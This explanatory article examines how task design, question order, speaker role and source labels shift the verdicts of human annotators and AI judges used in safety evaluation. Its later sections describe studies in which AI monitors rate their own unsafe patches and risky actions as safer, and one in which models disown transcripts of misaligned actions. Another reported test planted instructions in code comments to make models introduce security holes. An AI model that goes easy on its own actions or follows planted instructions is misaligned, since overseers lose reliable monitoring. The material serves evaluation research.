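Famous experiments are a poor guide to how often order matters, because researchers designed many of them to produce an effect. Smith describes two broader searches for unplanned effects. In a 1971 Detroit survey, 113 attitude questions came after different material in different versions of the questionnaire. Eight showed a significant difference, but about six would have done so by chance, and the researchers thought only three were real. In the 1988 General Social Survey, Smith judged that 6 of 358 questions showed real effects. These results suggest one unplanned effect in every 40 to 60 questions.

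That is probably too low, because both surveys kept closely related questions together in a fixed order, and those are the most likely to affect each other. *Context Effects in Attitude Surveys* (Tourangeau, Singer and Presser, 2003) changed the order of key questions about privacy, and four of its five experiments produced significant effects in each of two surveys. Order effects are therefore rare among questions in general but may be common among questions on one subject.

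Some effects do not replicate, and others change direction. In one survey, fewer people said they were "very happy" in general when they had first been asked about their marriage. Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest that people left marriage out of their answer about general happiness because they had already covered it. But in the surveys Smith analysed, asking about marriage first increased reported general happiness, mostly among people who were very happily married.

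In the abortion experiment, by contrast, the effect is reliable but its cause is unclear. Stark and colleagues found a significant effect in 12 of 14 samples. People may subtract the risk of a birth defect from the reasons a married woman might have, or her wish for no more children may seem a weaker reason next to a birth defect. Both explanations require people to see the birth defect as the better reason. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, about equal shares accepted each reason when asked about it first, yet asking about the birth defect first still lowered support for the married woman by 3.4 to 10.7 points. Smith found that the effect was about 13 points both among people who accepted abortion for a birth defect and among people who did not. This is another problem for the subtraction explanation, because the second group had no accepted reason to subtract.

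Question order can change the level of support without changing comparisons much. In one German sample, support for a married woman's right to an abortion was 80.2% when that question came first and 59.6% when it came second. Yet across countries, results in the two orders correlated strongly (0.91 to 0.99 for the four questions that Stark and colleagues studied). Similarly, changing the format of a safety benchmark might shift every model's harmful-response rate but leave the ranking intact. Researchers would have to check this, because Kalton and Schuman cite several surveys in which the version of the question did change the comparisons.

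### Facts are not immune

Earlier research cited in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) found that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual questions. But factual answers can also change a lot. Kalton and Schuman describe a telephone experiment on family income. In one version, interviewers asked whether it was more than $5,000, then raised the amount until the person said "no". In another, they started at $25,000 and lowered the amount until the person said "yes". The share reporting $15,000 or more was 37.5% in the first version and 63.7% in the second. In both versions, people could also finish sooner by settling on one of the first amounts offered.

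Some changes that preserve a question's content make factual answers more accurate. In a US crime survey, people who first answered a series of questions about their attitudes to crime reported about 20% more personal crimes and 13% more property crimes. Researchers who studied the increase concluded that these people were reporting more of what had happened to them. In health surveys, adding a few redundant words to a question led people to report more health problems, possibly because they had longer to think. The researchers counted this as an improvement because other studies had shown that people usually underreport health problems.

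Kalton and Schuman also identify questions that mix fact and evaluation, such as whether a neighbourhood has street noise. Safety verdicts often mix the two as well. The record shows whether an agent deleted a folder, but someone has to judge whether the instruction "free up some disk space" gave it permission. Written definitions help only if people use them. In a check on the 1966 sample census of England and Wales, one householder in six had given the wrong number of rooms, mainly because people relied on their own idea of a room and ignored the official definition.

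### Five ways to label the same tweets

These findings matter for AI because developers train and test models on labels that people provide. Kern and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five task designs. Every tweet received three sets of labels under each design, and everyone read the same definitions, so only the arrangement of the task differed. The table shows the share of labels that marked a tweet as offensive or hateful.

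| Task design | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

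The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design, because it needs the fewest clicks. People may have satisficed by choosing one label when both applied, or they may have concentrated too much on the difference between the two. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and the researchers say they should have added a design with the buttons in reverse order. When people went through all the tweets twice, they applied each label less often on the second pass, possibly because they were tired.

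The majority labels for individual tweets also differed between designs. Kern and colleagues measured how well they matched using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For hate speech, alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Some of this disagreement would have occurred without any change of design, because each majority came from only three people. The study had no second group working under the same design to show how much. The overall shares in the table are therefore better evidence of an effect than the agreement scores.

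The researchers then trained the language model BERT on the labels from each design, repeating the training ten times. They tested the models on new tweets with labels from all five designs and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive labels and the share of negative labels that a model predicts correctly. For offensive language, balanced accuracy was 77.2% for models trained on the single-screen labels and between 79.2% and 80.2% for models trained on the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

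These differences are modest, and models did no better when their test labels came from the same design as their training labels. On a second measure of performance, the source of the test labels made more difference than the source of the training labels. This matters for evaluating judges because researchers count a judge's errors against human labels. A judge that marked 30% of these tweets as hate speech would look too strict compared with the single-screen labels, where the figure was 26.8%, and too lenient compared with the labels from people who labelled every tweet for hate speech first, where it was 33.5%.

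Kern and colleagues could not say which design was right, because hate speech has no agreed true label. They recommend using several designs, so that a dataset does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Their study covered only English-language tweets and American annotators. It did not establish whether language models that label text are sensitive to the same choices, but researchers have since tested this on the same tweets.

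## Do language models react to question design as people do?

In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues ran classic survey experiments on language models, varying the order of the options, the answer scale and whether "don't know" was available. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports that these variations changed the models' answers, but not in any consistent pattern. The models were from the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-3.

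Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that much of the movement came from the way the options were labelled and ordered. Their study, which now covers 43 models, used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Each prompt listed the options under letters, and the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter. They then repeated the question with the options in other orders. If a model chooses by content, each letter should come up equally often once all the orders are averaged. With k options, the bias towards "A" is therefore

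A-bias = P(model chooses "A", averaged over all orders) − 1/k.

Every model had a substantial bias towards "A", and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias remained when the researchers also shuffled the position of that letter, so it was not simply the primacy effect seen in people who read a list. After the researchers averaged over the answer orders, models trained only to continue text gave nearly equal probability to every answer, even for a question about having given birth in the past year, to which most people answer "no". The answers of models trained to follow instructions varied more between questions. GPT-4 came closest to the US population, but its answers were nearer to the census figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

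Newer models show a more consistent effect of order. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, asking each version 25 times. Reversing the options moved "1 = Very important" from the top of the list to the bottom without changing its number or label. All nine models chose this option more often when it came last, with increases from 5% to more than twentyfold. The models behaved more like people who hear a list than people who read one, even though they received the questions as text.

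Larger models were generally more consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers after the reversal on 69% of the questions, while the smallest Llama model did so on none. But paraphrasing changed even the largest models' answers to some questions.

### Do models tend to say yes?

Braun tested acquiescence on five models, using nine tasks based on legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral question was, for example, whether a contract clause was valid or void. The other versions were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" An acquiescent model should accept the clause more often when the neutral question becomes a yes/no question. In English, answers equivalent to "void" rose instead, by 31% to 203% depending on the model. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes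 that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether that means agreement or disagreement.

The counts do not support the second part of that conclusion. Answering "no" to the "disagree" question means that the clause is valid, but Braun compares it with the neutral answer "void". GPT-4o chose the equivalent of "valid" for 2,129 of the 3,394 neutral English questions, and answered "no" to 1,476 of the "disagree" questions. All five models answered "no" less often than they gave the neutral answer with the same meaning. The neutral question also always listed the same option first, so a preference for the first option could explain part of the difference.

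Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" versions avoids both problems. A consistent model would answer "yes" to one version of each question and "no" to the other, for a total of 3,394 "yes" answers. Llama-3.3-70B gave 4,414, so it answered "yes" to both versions of at least 1,020 questions. Three other models also gave too many "yes" answers, while GPT-4o gave 59 too few. Four of the five models therefore look acquiescent, like the people who agreed with opposite statements about crime, although some of the contradictions may come from difficulty with the double negative.

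A model's "yes" can reflect a bias towards the word itself, its position in the prompt or the affirmative verdict. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these biases in ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 moral dilemmas. Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action and, in a separate request, whether they opposed it, and varied whether "yes" or "no" came first.

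Suppose that "yes" is printed first, and a model endorses the action 80% of the time when "yes" is the endorsing answer but 30% of the time when "no" is. The gap of 0.5 combines the pull of the word "yes" with the pull of the first position. If the gap falls to 0.1 when "no" is printed first, then

pull of the word = (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3, and pull of the first position = (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2.

Huang tested for a bias towards the affirmative verdict by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varying which label meant which verdict.

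Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1, made up of a −0.70 pull towards the word "no" and a −0.21 pull towards the last position. Its pull towards the affirmative verdict was close to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no gap on the yes/no questions (−0.08), but its pull towards the affirmative verdict was +0.42 when the labels were A and B. One possible reason is that a pull towards the word "no" had offset it on the yes/no questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resembles Braun's description, while GPT-5.6-Luna resembles an acquiescent person, so findings about one model don't reliably apply to another.

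### The same tweets under twelve task designs

The most direct comparison with people uses the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label them for offensive language and hate speech. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral and ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. The definitions stayed the same, but the researchers varied three features of the task:

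- The model gave both labels in one answer, with either offensive language or hate speech first, or gave them in separate requests.
- Each request contained one tweet or a batch of six.
- The prompt asked for labels alone or for labels with a confidence score from 0% to 100%.

These choices give 12 task designs (3 × 2 × 2), any of which a research team might reasonably use. Batching, for example, cuts the cost by about 76%. The researchers ran every combination of model and design three times.

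They measured agreement with kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, suppose two designs each produce a hate speech label for 30% of the tweets. Random labels at that rate would match on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the tweets. If the labels from the two designs match on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.76.

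That was also the median Reiter and colleagues found when they changed the task design but kept the model. When they repeated the same design, the median was 0.91, which in this example would mean agreement on 96% of the tweets. The comparison probably understates the difference, because the figure for repeats compares single runs, while the figure for different designs compares majority labels from three runs, which contain less noise. A team that only repeated its own design would have seen labels that looked very stable.

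The next table shows how each choice changed the share of tweets that the models labelled offensive or hateful. The figures are in percentage points, with the range across the seven models in brackets.

| Change in task design | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels together, offensive language first (instead of separate requests) | +2.7 (−0.1 to +6.8) | +2.3 (−5.5 to +11.7) |
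| Both labels together, hate speech first (instead of separate requests) | +1.1 (−2.2 to +5.0) | −0.7 (−8.8 to +3.8) |
| Asking for confidence | +2.3 (−0.3 to +4.6) | −1.0 (−12.3 to +2.7) |
| Six tweets per request instead of one | −5.9 (−20.0 to +0.3) | +1.8 (−4.2 to +11.0) |

Every range includes both increases and decreases, so the averages are of little use for correcting a particular model. Llama 3.1 8B, which was also by far the least consistent on repeats, strongly affects some of the averages. Without it, asking for confidence would raise the average hate speech share by 0.9 points instead of lowering it by 1.0, and the average effect of batching on offensive language would shrink from −5.9 to −3.5 points.

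### How much uncertainty the choice of design adds

To find out how much each source of variation matters, Reiter and colleagues calculated the share of tweets labelled positive for every model m, design d and run r. They then split each share into parts:

share = μ + η(m) + δ(d) + ζ(m,d) + ε(m,d,r).

Here μ is the overall average, η is the model's general tendency to label more or less than average, and δ is the average effect of the design. ζ is the additional effect that a design has on a particular model, and ε is the variation between runs. The choice of design affects both δ and ζ, so the researchers add the two variances.

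They divide the total variance by the sampling variance, which is the uncertainty that comes from having only 3,000 tweets. The result is the design effect, a measure that the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys. A value of 1 means that sampling is the only source of uncertainty. Each row of the table adds one source of uncertainty to those above it.

| Source of variation | Offensive language: standard deviation | Design effect so far | Hate speech: standard deviation | Design effect so far |
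|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.75 points | 1.0 | 0.86 points | 1.0 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 57.7 | 5.72 | 45.5 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 76.7 | 6.93 | 110.6 |

Reiter and colleagues call the variation from task design and choice of model "instrument uncertainty". Including every source of it widens the 95% margin of error for offensive language from ±1.5 to ±12.8 percentage points. The estimate from 3,000 tweets is then about as uncertain as one from a random sample of 39 tweets with no instrument uncertainty.

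The design effect depends on the size of the dataset, because more tweets reduce the sampling variance but not the instrument uncertainty. With 300 tweets and the same instrument uncertainty, the design effect for offensive language would be only about 8.6. The standard deviations are therefore easier to apply to other studies. However, they describe offensive language and hate speech in tweets, and the harmful-response rate of a safety benchmark may vary by a different amount. A benchmark with one judge and one prompt cannot measure this uncertainty, however many replies it includes.

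### Are models more sensitive than people?

In the abstract of *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, the share of labels marked positive varies about twice as much across task designs for models as it does for people. The standard deviation for offensive language is 5.60 percentage points for models and 3.31 for people, and for hate speech it is 5.72 and 2.70. However, half of the models' designs asked for confidence, while none of the five human versions did. Without those designs, the models' standard deviations fall to 4.63 and 5.13 percentage points, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human ones.

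The remaining gap compares individual models with a group of more than 900 people, who produced the human labels. If a design made some of these people stricter and others more lenient, their reactions would partly cancel out in the overall share. The models' figure, however, includes the differences between individual models' reactions. A typical person might therefore be as sensitive to the design as a typical model. Still, the comparison with the group is the relevant one for a developer who plans to replace a group of annotators with one model.

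The direction of the effects also differed. Asking for both labels together lowered the share that people marked as offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the models' share by 2.7 points when the offensive-language label came first. A developer who had tested the design on people would have expected the models to change in the opposite direction, whether or not satisficing explains the human result.

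### Why confidence scores were not enough

A cheaper check would be to ask the model how confident it is in each label and review those with low confidence. Reiter and colleagues found that this works in part. They measured it with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tweet whose label changed between designs had lower average confidence than a randomly chosen tweet whose label stayed the same. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The results ranged from 0.68 to 0.93. GPT-5.4 reached 0.93 for both kinds of label, while GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.71 for offensive language.

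The scores also depend on the task design, which makes them harder to use than those figures suggest. Putting six tweets in one request lowered average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 points, so with a fixed cut-off, the tweets sent for review would depend on the batch size. Asking for confidence also changed the labels themselves. The researcher cannot tell from a ranking of doubtful tweets whether another design would raise or lower the overall share.

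A model's stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether people would agree with its label, though it was a better guide to whether the model would repeat the label under another question design. The average gap between stated confidence and the rate of agreement was 16 to 22 percentage points for individual human annotators, but 5 to 6 points for the same model under another design.

### Where the comparison with survey respondents breaks down

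Running one model 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of how that model answers, including its biases, but it does not sample 1,000 different sets of beliefs and habits, as a survey of 1,000 people does. Statistical analysis has to account for this. Repeating a dilemma also does not show how a model would react to a new one, so Huang based the margins of error on at most 18 dilemmas, despite making 1.35 million requests.

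Giving the model different personal profiles does not fully solve the problem. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 answer 22 new questions as each of 1,271 people from an earlier survey in Baltimore, using their demographic details and previous answers. The researchers registered the predictions before the real survey began. The simulated answers ranked the questions by average response in roughly the right order (rank correlation 0.71), but they varied less than the real answers (average variance 0.06, compared with 0.10).

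Models also differ from people in ways that make experiments easier. A model that receives each question in a new conversation has no memory of its earlier answers, so researchers do not need a split ballot. They can give the same model every version of a question and see which individual answers change. Fatigue cannot build up between requests either, because each one starts from the same state. Other items in the same request can still affect an answer, as the batches of six showed.

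Satisficing is harder to rule out. Rupprecht and colleagues found that small models and long answer scales produced less stable answers, which fits the theory. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest instead that small models may not have learned to answer multiple-choice questions at all. If lack of effort were the cause, more reasoning should help. In Huang's tests, Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting, but GPT-5.6-Luna kept favouring the affirmative verdict at every setting.

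*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a method that works while its psychological explanation fails. The study randomly varied details like gender, religion and nationality in short descriptions of fictional people, such as job applicants. Earlier research had found that this method hides a study's purpose from human respondents, who then give fewer of the answers they think others want to hear. About 500 people rated the descriptions in each of four surveys, and eleven models rated them too.

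In one survey, people rated Muslims and people from mainly Muslim countries as less socially close to them. Some models did the reverse and rated people from Syria well above people from Poland or Ukraine. However, negative biases against these groups appeared in tests that mentioned group membership less openly. Weeber and colleagues think naming a group triggers the socially acceptable answers that models learn in training, so descriptions that hide the survey's purpose from people reveal it to models. Randomly varying the details still allowed the researchers to measure how much each one changed a model's rating.

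The experimental methods of survey research transfer to models fairly well. Shuffling the options exposed the bias towards "A", and reversing both the question and the order of its answers separated the effect of a word from the effect of its position. But explanations of human answers based on effort, memory or a wish to look good need separate evidence for models. Testing a judge's instructions on human readers can reveal an ambiguous definition, but only a test on the judge will show in which direction a change in the task shifts its verdicts.

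## Does it matter who appears as the speaker?

A developer can get a verdict on the deleted backups with the least computation by asking the agent that deleted them. The developer adds one more user message to the conversation, such as "How risky was that?", and the system can reuse the computation stored for the earlier messages. This is the replayed layout from the backup example, in which the deletion appears in the judge's own turn. The developer can instead quote the record in a new conversation with the same model.

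Changing who appears as the speaker can properly change the verdict. If the user had typed the delete command, for example, the deletion would have been authorised. But whether code contains a security hole does not depend on who wrote it. A judge that rates the same code as safer when the judge appears to be its author must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, call this error self-attribution bias.

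### The same action in three places

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared ratings in three formats.

| Format | Where the action appears | What the user asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In a new user message, as a proposal with no stated author | A rating of the proposed action |
| Previous turn | In an earlier assistant turn | A rating of the action above |
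| Same turn | In the reply that the judge is still writing | An action, followed by a rating of it |

The coding tests used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. In the correctness test, models wrote patches (proposed code changes) and rated them from 1 to 10. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but faulty patches would be common. For the harmfulness test, they planted instructions in code comments to introduce a security hole. They kept only the cases where the model obeyed, then asked how risky the patch was and whether the project should accept it.

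Two more tests covered tool use. One simulated computer tasks such as sorting email and following links, and the other used scenarios in which an assistant can leak confidential documents.

In all four settings, models tended to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the format implied that it was their own. In one setting, they became five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch. In the computer tasks, judges rated some actions 9 or 10 for risk in the baseline format but 0 when they appeared to have taken those actions themselves. These reversals were uncommon, but they occurred about 5 to 10 times as often as reversals in the opposite direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier study of the bias, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

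The computer-use results exclude cases where the model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, or took a safer one instead. They therefore describe how judges behave after accepting the premise, and the average over all attempts could differ.

### Stating the author changes little

Khullar and colleagues tested whether models go easy on anything they believe is theirs. They kept the baseline format and changed only the stated author of an insecure patch, attributing it to the judge, to another model or to nobody. A given judge's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Ratings fell much further when the judge had written the patch in an earlier turn, although the prompt didn't say who wrote it.

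The full effect depends on who wrote the patch as well as where it appears. When the researchers placed each model's patches in the other models' assistant turns, leniency was weak or absent for most pairs. It was strongest when the judge had written the patch itself. Judging is on-policy when a model judges text it has just produced, and off-policy when the text comes from another source.

Models showed little leniency towards their own patches in the baseline format, which gives no clue to authorship. In the coding tests, the bias was therefore strongest when the judge had both written the patch and saw it appear where the judge's own output would normally go.

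Results on other tasks were less consistent. The computer-use test contained only actions from other sources, yet the ratings still shifted. In an off-policy test, where models rated short texts about ethical dilemmas that they had not written, seven of the ten models became harsher when the text was placed in their own turn. Gemma 3 27B became 2.42 points harsher, while Claude 3.5 Haiku became 0.74 points more lenient. A monitor that reads a different model's transcript replayed as chat turns is also off-policy, so its verdicts may shift, but these results do not show in which direction.

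The bias showed no consistent change when the researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating insecure patches. They do report that the bias weakens when the reasoning traces are longer. They suggest this happens because the extra text makes the exchange less like the one in which the model acted, which would mean that the model had not become better at spotting its own mistakes.

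### Why recorded examples overrate self-monitoring

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of recorded actions because they can label the set once and reuse it. Most of those actions come from other models, so the test is off-policy, whereas a model that checks its own work in a live product monitors on-policy.

Khullar and colleagues measured the difference with AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used earlier for confidence scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch receives a higher correctness rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counted as half. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on other models' patches, whether they appeared in a previous turn or the same turn. On its own patches, it scored 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. A score of 0.89 means it would rank about 11 in 100 pairs of its own patches the wrong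 way round, rather than the 1 in 100 expected from the test on other models' patches.

Some of that fall could have another cause, because the two tests use different patches. A model that cannot write a working patch may also be unable to see why its attempt fails, whatever the format. Comparing formats gives better evidence of bias because the patch stays the same. In those comparisons, ratings also depart much more from the baseline when a model judges its own patch.

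A shift in ratings also makes any cut-off chosen in advance unreliable. Suppose a monitor blocks actions with a risk rating of 6 or more, and recorded dangerous actions usually receive a 7. If the live agent rates its own equally dangerous actions two points lower, they receive a 5 and go ahead. A test on the recorded actions would have shown a false negative rate near zero. Judging the action in a new conversation avoids this format, but a developer who has seen only the results for recorded actions has no reason to make the change.

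Recorded examples may also look to the judge like text it didn't write. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when someone has inserted text into their turns, a technique called prefilling. The researchers used harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and inserted answers that contradicted the model's usual preference. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9% to 35% of these answers, depending on how they had been inserted, and never disowned an answer it had written itself.

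Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of the transcripts in which earlier assistant turns described seriously misaligned actions. The researchers had no genuine examples of such behaviour by Claude Opus 4.5, so they could not check how often it would deny writing those. Some models also relied on poor clues to authorship. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful coding runs as their own than failed ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had inserted.

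Self-attribution bias often disappears off-policy, possibly because the judge treats the recorded action as someone else's. This is a conjecture, because Wang and colleagues did not collect risk ratings. Models almost never remarked on inserted turns when asked only to continue a conversation, but this does not show that they accepted the text as their own. In the preference tests, models often returned to their usual answer without identifying the inserted one as foreign, and there was almost no correlation between returning to the usual answer and identifying the inserted one (r = 0.08).

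The size of the bias in real agent work remains unclear. Khullar and colleagues describe their prompts and datasets as simple. They did not study long tasks with many turns or transcripts automatically shortened to save space, and they had few cases in which a model took an extremely harmful action without being pushed. The effect could also be larger in live use than in their same-turn test, because the test used actions from runs in which the model had not also been asked for a rating. Those actions were not quite what it would have written if asked for both.

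### How models represent their own turns

Research on other tasks shows that the role label alone can change what a model does with a mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Tsui then measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

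A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, because the models corrected the same error when it appeared in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. In two small models, Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the two roles. Shifting this activity towards the "user" side made the models correct more errors in their own replies.

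Tsui inserted the errors, so the 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models overlook their own errors in practice. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's message. The models then caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

Reasoning models generally had little or no blind spot, but extra reasoning did not reliably reduce self-attribution bias. The tasks may explain the difference. Tsui's models had to notice a mistake without being asked, and reasoning models have learned from many examples of self-correction. A judge asked to rate risk is already looking for problems, so a habit of stopping to check may add less.

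Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for traces of the role label inside 25 open-weight models by placing the same text in an assistant, user or system message. In 13 models, the internal representation of the assistant version was distinct from the other two. Seven of those models could also recognise the message as their own when asked, and no model without this distinct representation could. When the researchers edited the representation in six of the seven, all six stopped identifying the message as their own. Two of the models that recognised their messages, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, were also tested in the study of self-attribution bias.

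That experiment tests only the role, since the model need not have written the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) also varied who wrote the text. It measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had lower entropy when reading its own text than when reading text from four other models, and the gap was largest in the assistant turn. The base version, trained only to predict text, showed almost no such gap.

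They also asked the model whether someone had prefilled its answer. It replied by comparing the answer with what it had intended to write, without using the internal signals linked to surprise and entropy. These findings resemble the pattern in the patch ratings, where authorship and position both affected the ratings but a sentence about authorship had little effect. A model's greater certainty about its own text may make its ratings more lenient, but this is still conjecture, because G. and Lindsey did not measure ratings and Li and colleagues did not test whether editing the internal mark makes a judge stricter.

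A model may also tend not to contradict itself. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer, often with advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed 32.5% of its answers when the prompt hid its first choice, but only 13.1% when the choice was visible.

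The difference disappeared when the prompt said that another model wrote the visible answer. Changes occurred in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the statement about authorship clearly mattered here. This is consistent with the patch ratings if telling a model that another model wrote something releases it from a commitment, but telling it that it wrote something itself doesn't create one. Testing this would require putting a judge's own patch in its earlier turn and then telling the judge that someone else wrote it.

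### Answers labelled "expert", "human" or "model"

Stated sources can have a large effect when they suggest something about quality. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two answers and give a reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. After each pair, the prompt stated where the answers came from, for example a human author, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. The labels were invented, and the researchers swapped them while leaving the answers in place. For labels X and Y,

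shift = share choosing answer 1 when it has label X − share choosing answer 1 when it has label Y.

The table gives the shifts for creative writing in percentage points. A positive shift means the judge favours label X. Like a split ballot, the shift shows only net movement. The last column shows how often the judge's reason mentioned the label, taking the highest figure from the three comparisons.

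| Judge | "Human" over "language model" | "2025" over "1950" | "Educated" over "uneducated" | Reasons mentioning the label, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 31 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 29 | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 14 | 46 | 5.5% |

Labeling the author male or female produced shifts of only −6 to +4 points, with no consistent direction. The preference for humans over models was also weaker on the factual questions, at 6 points for GPT-4o. With 100 pairs, a 6-point shift could easily be chance. For example, if ten verdicts had followed the label and four had gone against it, the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.18.

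The researchers rank experts above humans, humans above models and models above unknown sources. On factual questions, GPT-4o's shift was 18 points for an expert and 7 points for a human, each compared with an unknown source. The top of the ranking has the least support, because no figures compare an expert directly with an ordinary human and GPT-4o is the only judge with an expert result.

Judges mentioned the source labels in no more than about 2% of their reasons, so a person checking those reasons would have missed the effect. They mentioned some other labels more often. On the factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons and Gemma in 46%, but the dates still shifted their verdicts by 32 and 37 points.

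These results are compatible with the finding that stated authorship hardly changed the ratings of patches. The labels "you" and "another model" give a judge little information about whether code is secure, while "expert" suggests knowledge and "uneducated" suggests a lack of it. A true expert label would be reasonable evidence for a judge that cannot check a factual answer, but a judge needs it less when it can find the security hole by reading the patch.

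The effect of a speaker label also depends on the form of the verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues made the judge choose between two answers with contrasting labels, whereas Khullar and colleagues had it score each patch separately. Suppose a judge would score two stories at 7.0 and 7.2, and a "human" label adds 0.3 points. Labelling the first story "human" would reverse the choice but barely change the average score. A difference of up to half a point between stated authors, considered small for the patches, could therefore decide many close comparisons. In a yes-or-no safety verdict, the same difference would matter only for items near the cut-off. This prediction still needs testing, because the source-label experiment used older models and no safety tasks.

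## Does the order of questions and answers change the verdict?

A judge reads its input in sequence, so an engineer has to choose the order of two replies in a comparison, multiple questions about one transcript, or multiple transcripts in one request. When the judge answers multiple questions, its earlier answers are already in the text when it reaches the later ones. None of these choices affects whether an agent should have deleted a backup folder. Researchers have studied the order of replies most, but with chat answers, summaries and test problems rather than safety cases.

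### Which reply comes first

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a reply because of its place in the prompt. The usual test swaps the two replies and counts how often the verdict changes. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces it to 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human comparisons of the answers. Later studies found that swapping the replies changed 25% to 50% of verdicts across a range of judges.

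Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of replies, A and B, and picks the safer reply in each pair twice, once with A shown first and once with B shown first. The table uses invented numbers to show how many pairs got each combination of verdicts.

| | B listed first, judge picks A | B listed first, judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A listed first, judge picks A | 45 (A both times) | 22 (first place both times) |
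| A listed first, judge picks B | 3 (second place both times) | 30 (B both times) |

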